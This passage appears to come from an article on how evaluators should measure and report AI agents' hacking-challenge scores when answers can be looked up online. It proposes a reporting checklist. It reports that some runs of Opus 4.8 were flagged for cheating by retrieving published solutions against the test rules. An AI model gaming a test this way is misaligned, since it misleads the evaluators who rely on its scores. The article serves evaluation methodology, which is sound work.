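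To judge the model, METR relied instead on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend. It concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art. This is reasonable, but the independent test contributed little to the conclusion, and some of the evidence came from the developer. OpenAI also had to approve the post, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

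Opus 4.8's results in the prompt experiment show the same problem on a small scale. With no rule, it passed 19 of 23 challenges (83%). Kouremetis and colleagues flagged 15 of the 23 runs, including four that failed. Counting the flagged runs as failures lowers the score to 35% (8 of 23), while discarding them raises it to 100% (8 of 8). Running the test again with the plain rule was more informative than rescoring the old runs, and the model solved 87% without any sign of cheating.

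### What a report should contain

Jain and CAISI both ask evaluators to describe their setup when they publish a score, and CAISI's own experience shows why this matters. It had been running SWE-bench Verified with internet access while other evaluators ran it without, and it learned this only by reading the transcripts they had posted. The following items would let readers who disagree about how to treat looked-up answers use the same report.

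| What to report | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| S, and exactly what the testers removed | The best estimate of what the agent can work out itself |
| O, and which sites and tools the agent could reach | What the agent achieves with the access an attacker would have |
| The share of passes with a retrieved answer, and whether it includes searches that found nothing | How much of O rests on published solutions |
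| The wording of the rules and the score for breaking them | Both can move the result more than a new model does |
| Who reviewed the transcripts and how many verdicts people checked | How many cases the review probably missed |
| Whether each task has a public solution, and in what form | Lets readers adjust the score to the targets they care about |
| H, and who the people were | What the agent adds to a person with a search engine |

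Several published reports include much of this, but none measured H. Cursor reports S, O and the share of passes that its auditor judged to be retrieved, but no human check of the auditor. Scale AI documents its sealed test thoroughly but reports no full open score to compare it with. Kouremetis and colleagues print their full prompts and count clean and flagged passes separately, but they never closed the network.

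A proper trial is expensive, so most reports will probably go on leaving H out. The list of public solutions can partly substitute for it, and one person can compile the list, as Rohlf did for the flaws in the GPT-4 study. If an agent's extra passes in the open run all come from tasks with a short working exploit online, a practised attacker probably gains little from the agent. If they come from tasks with only a vague description online, the agent has done work that many attackers could not.
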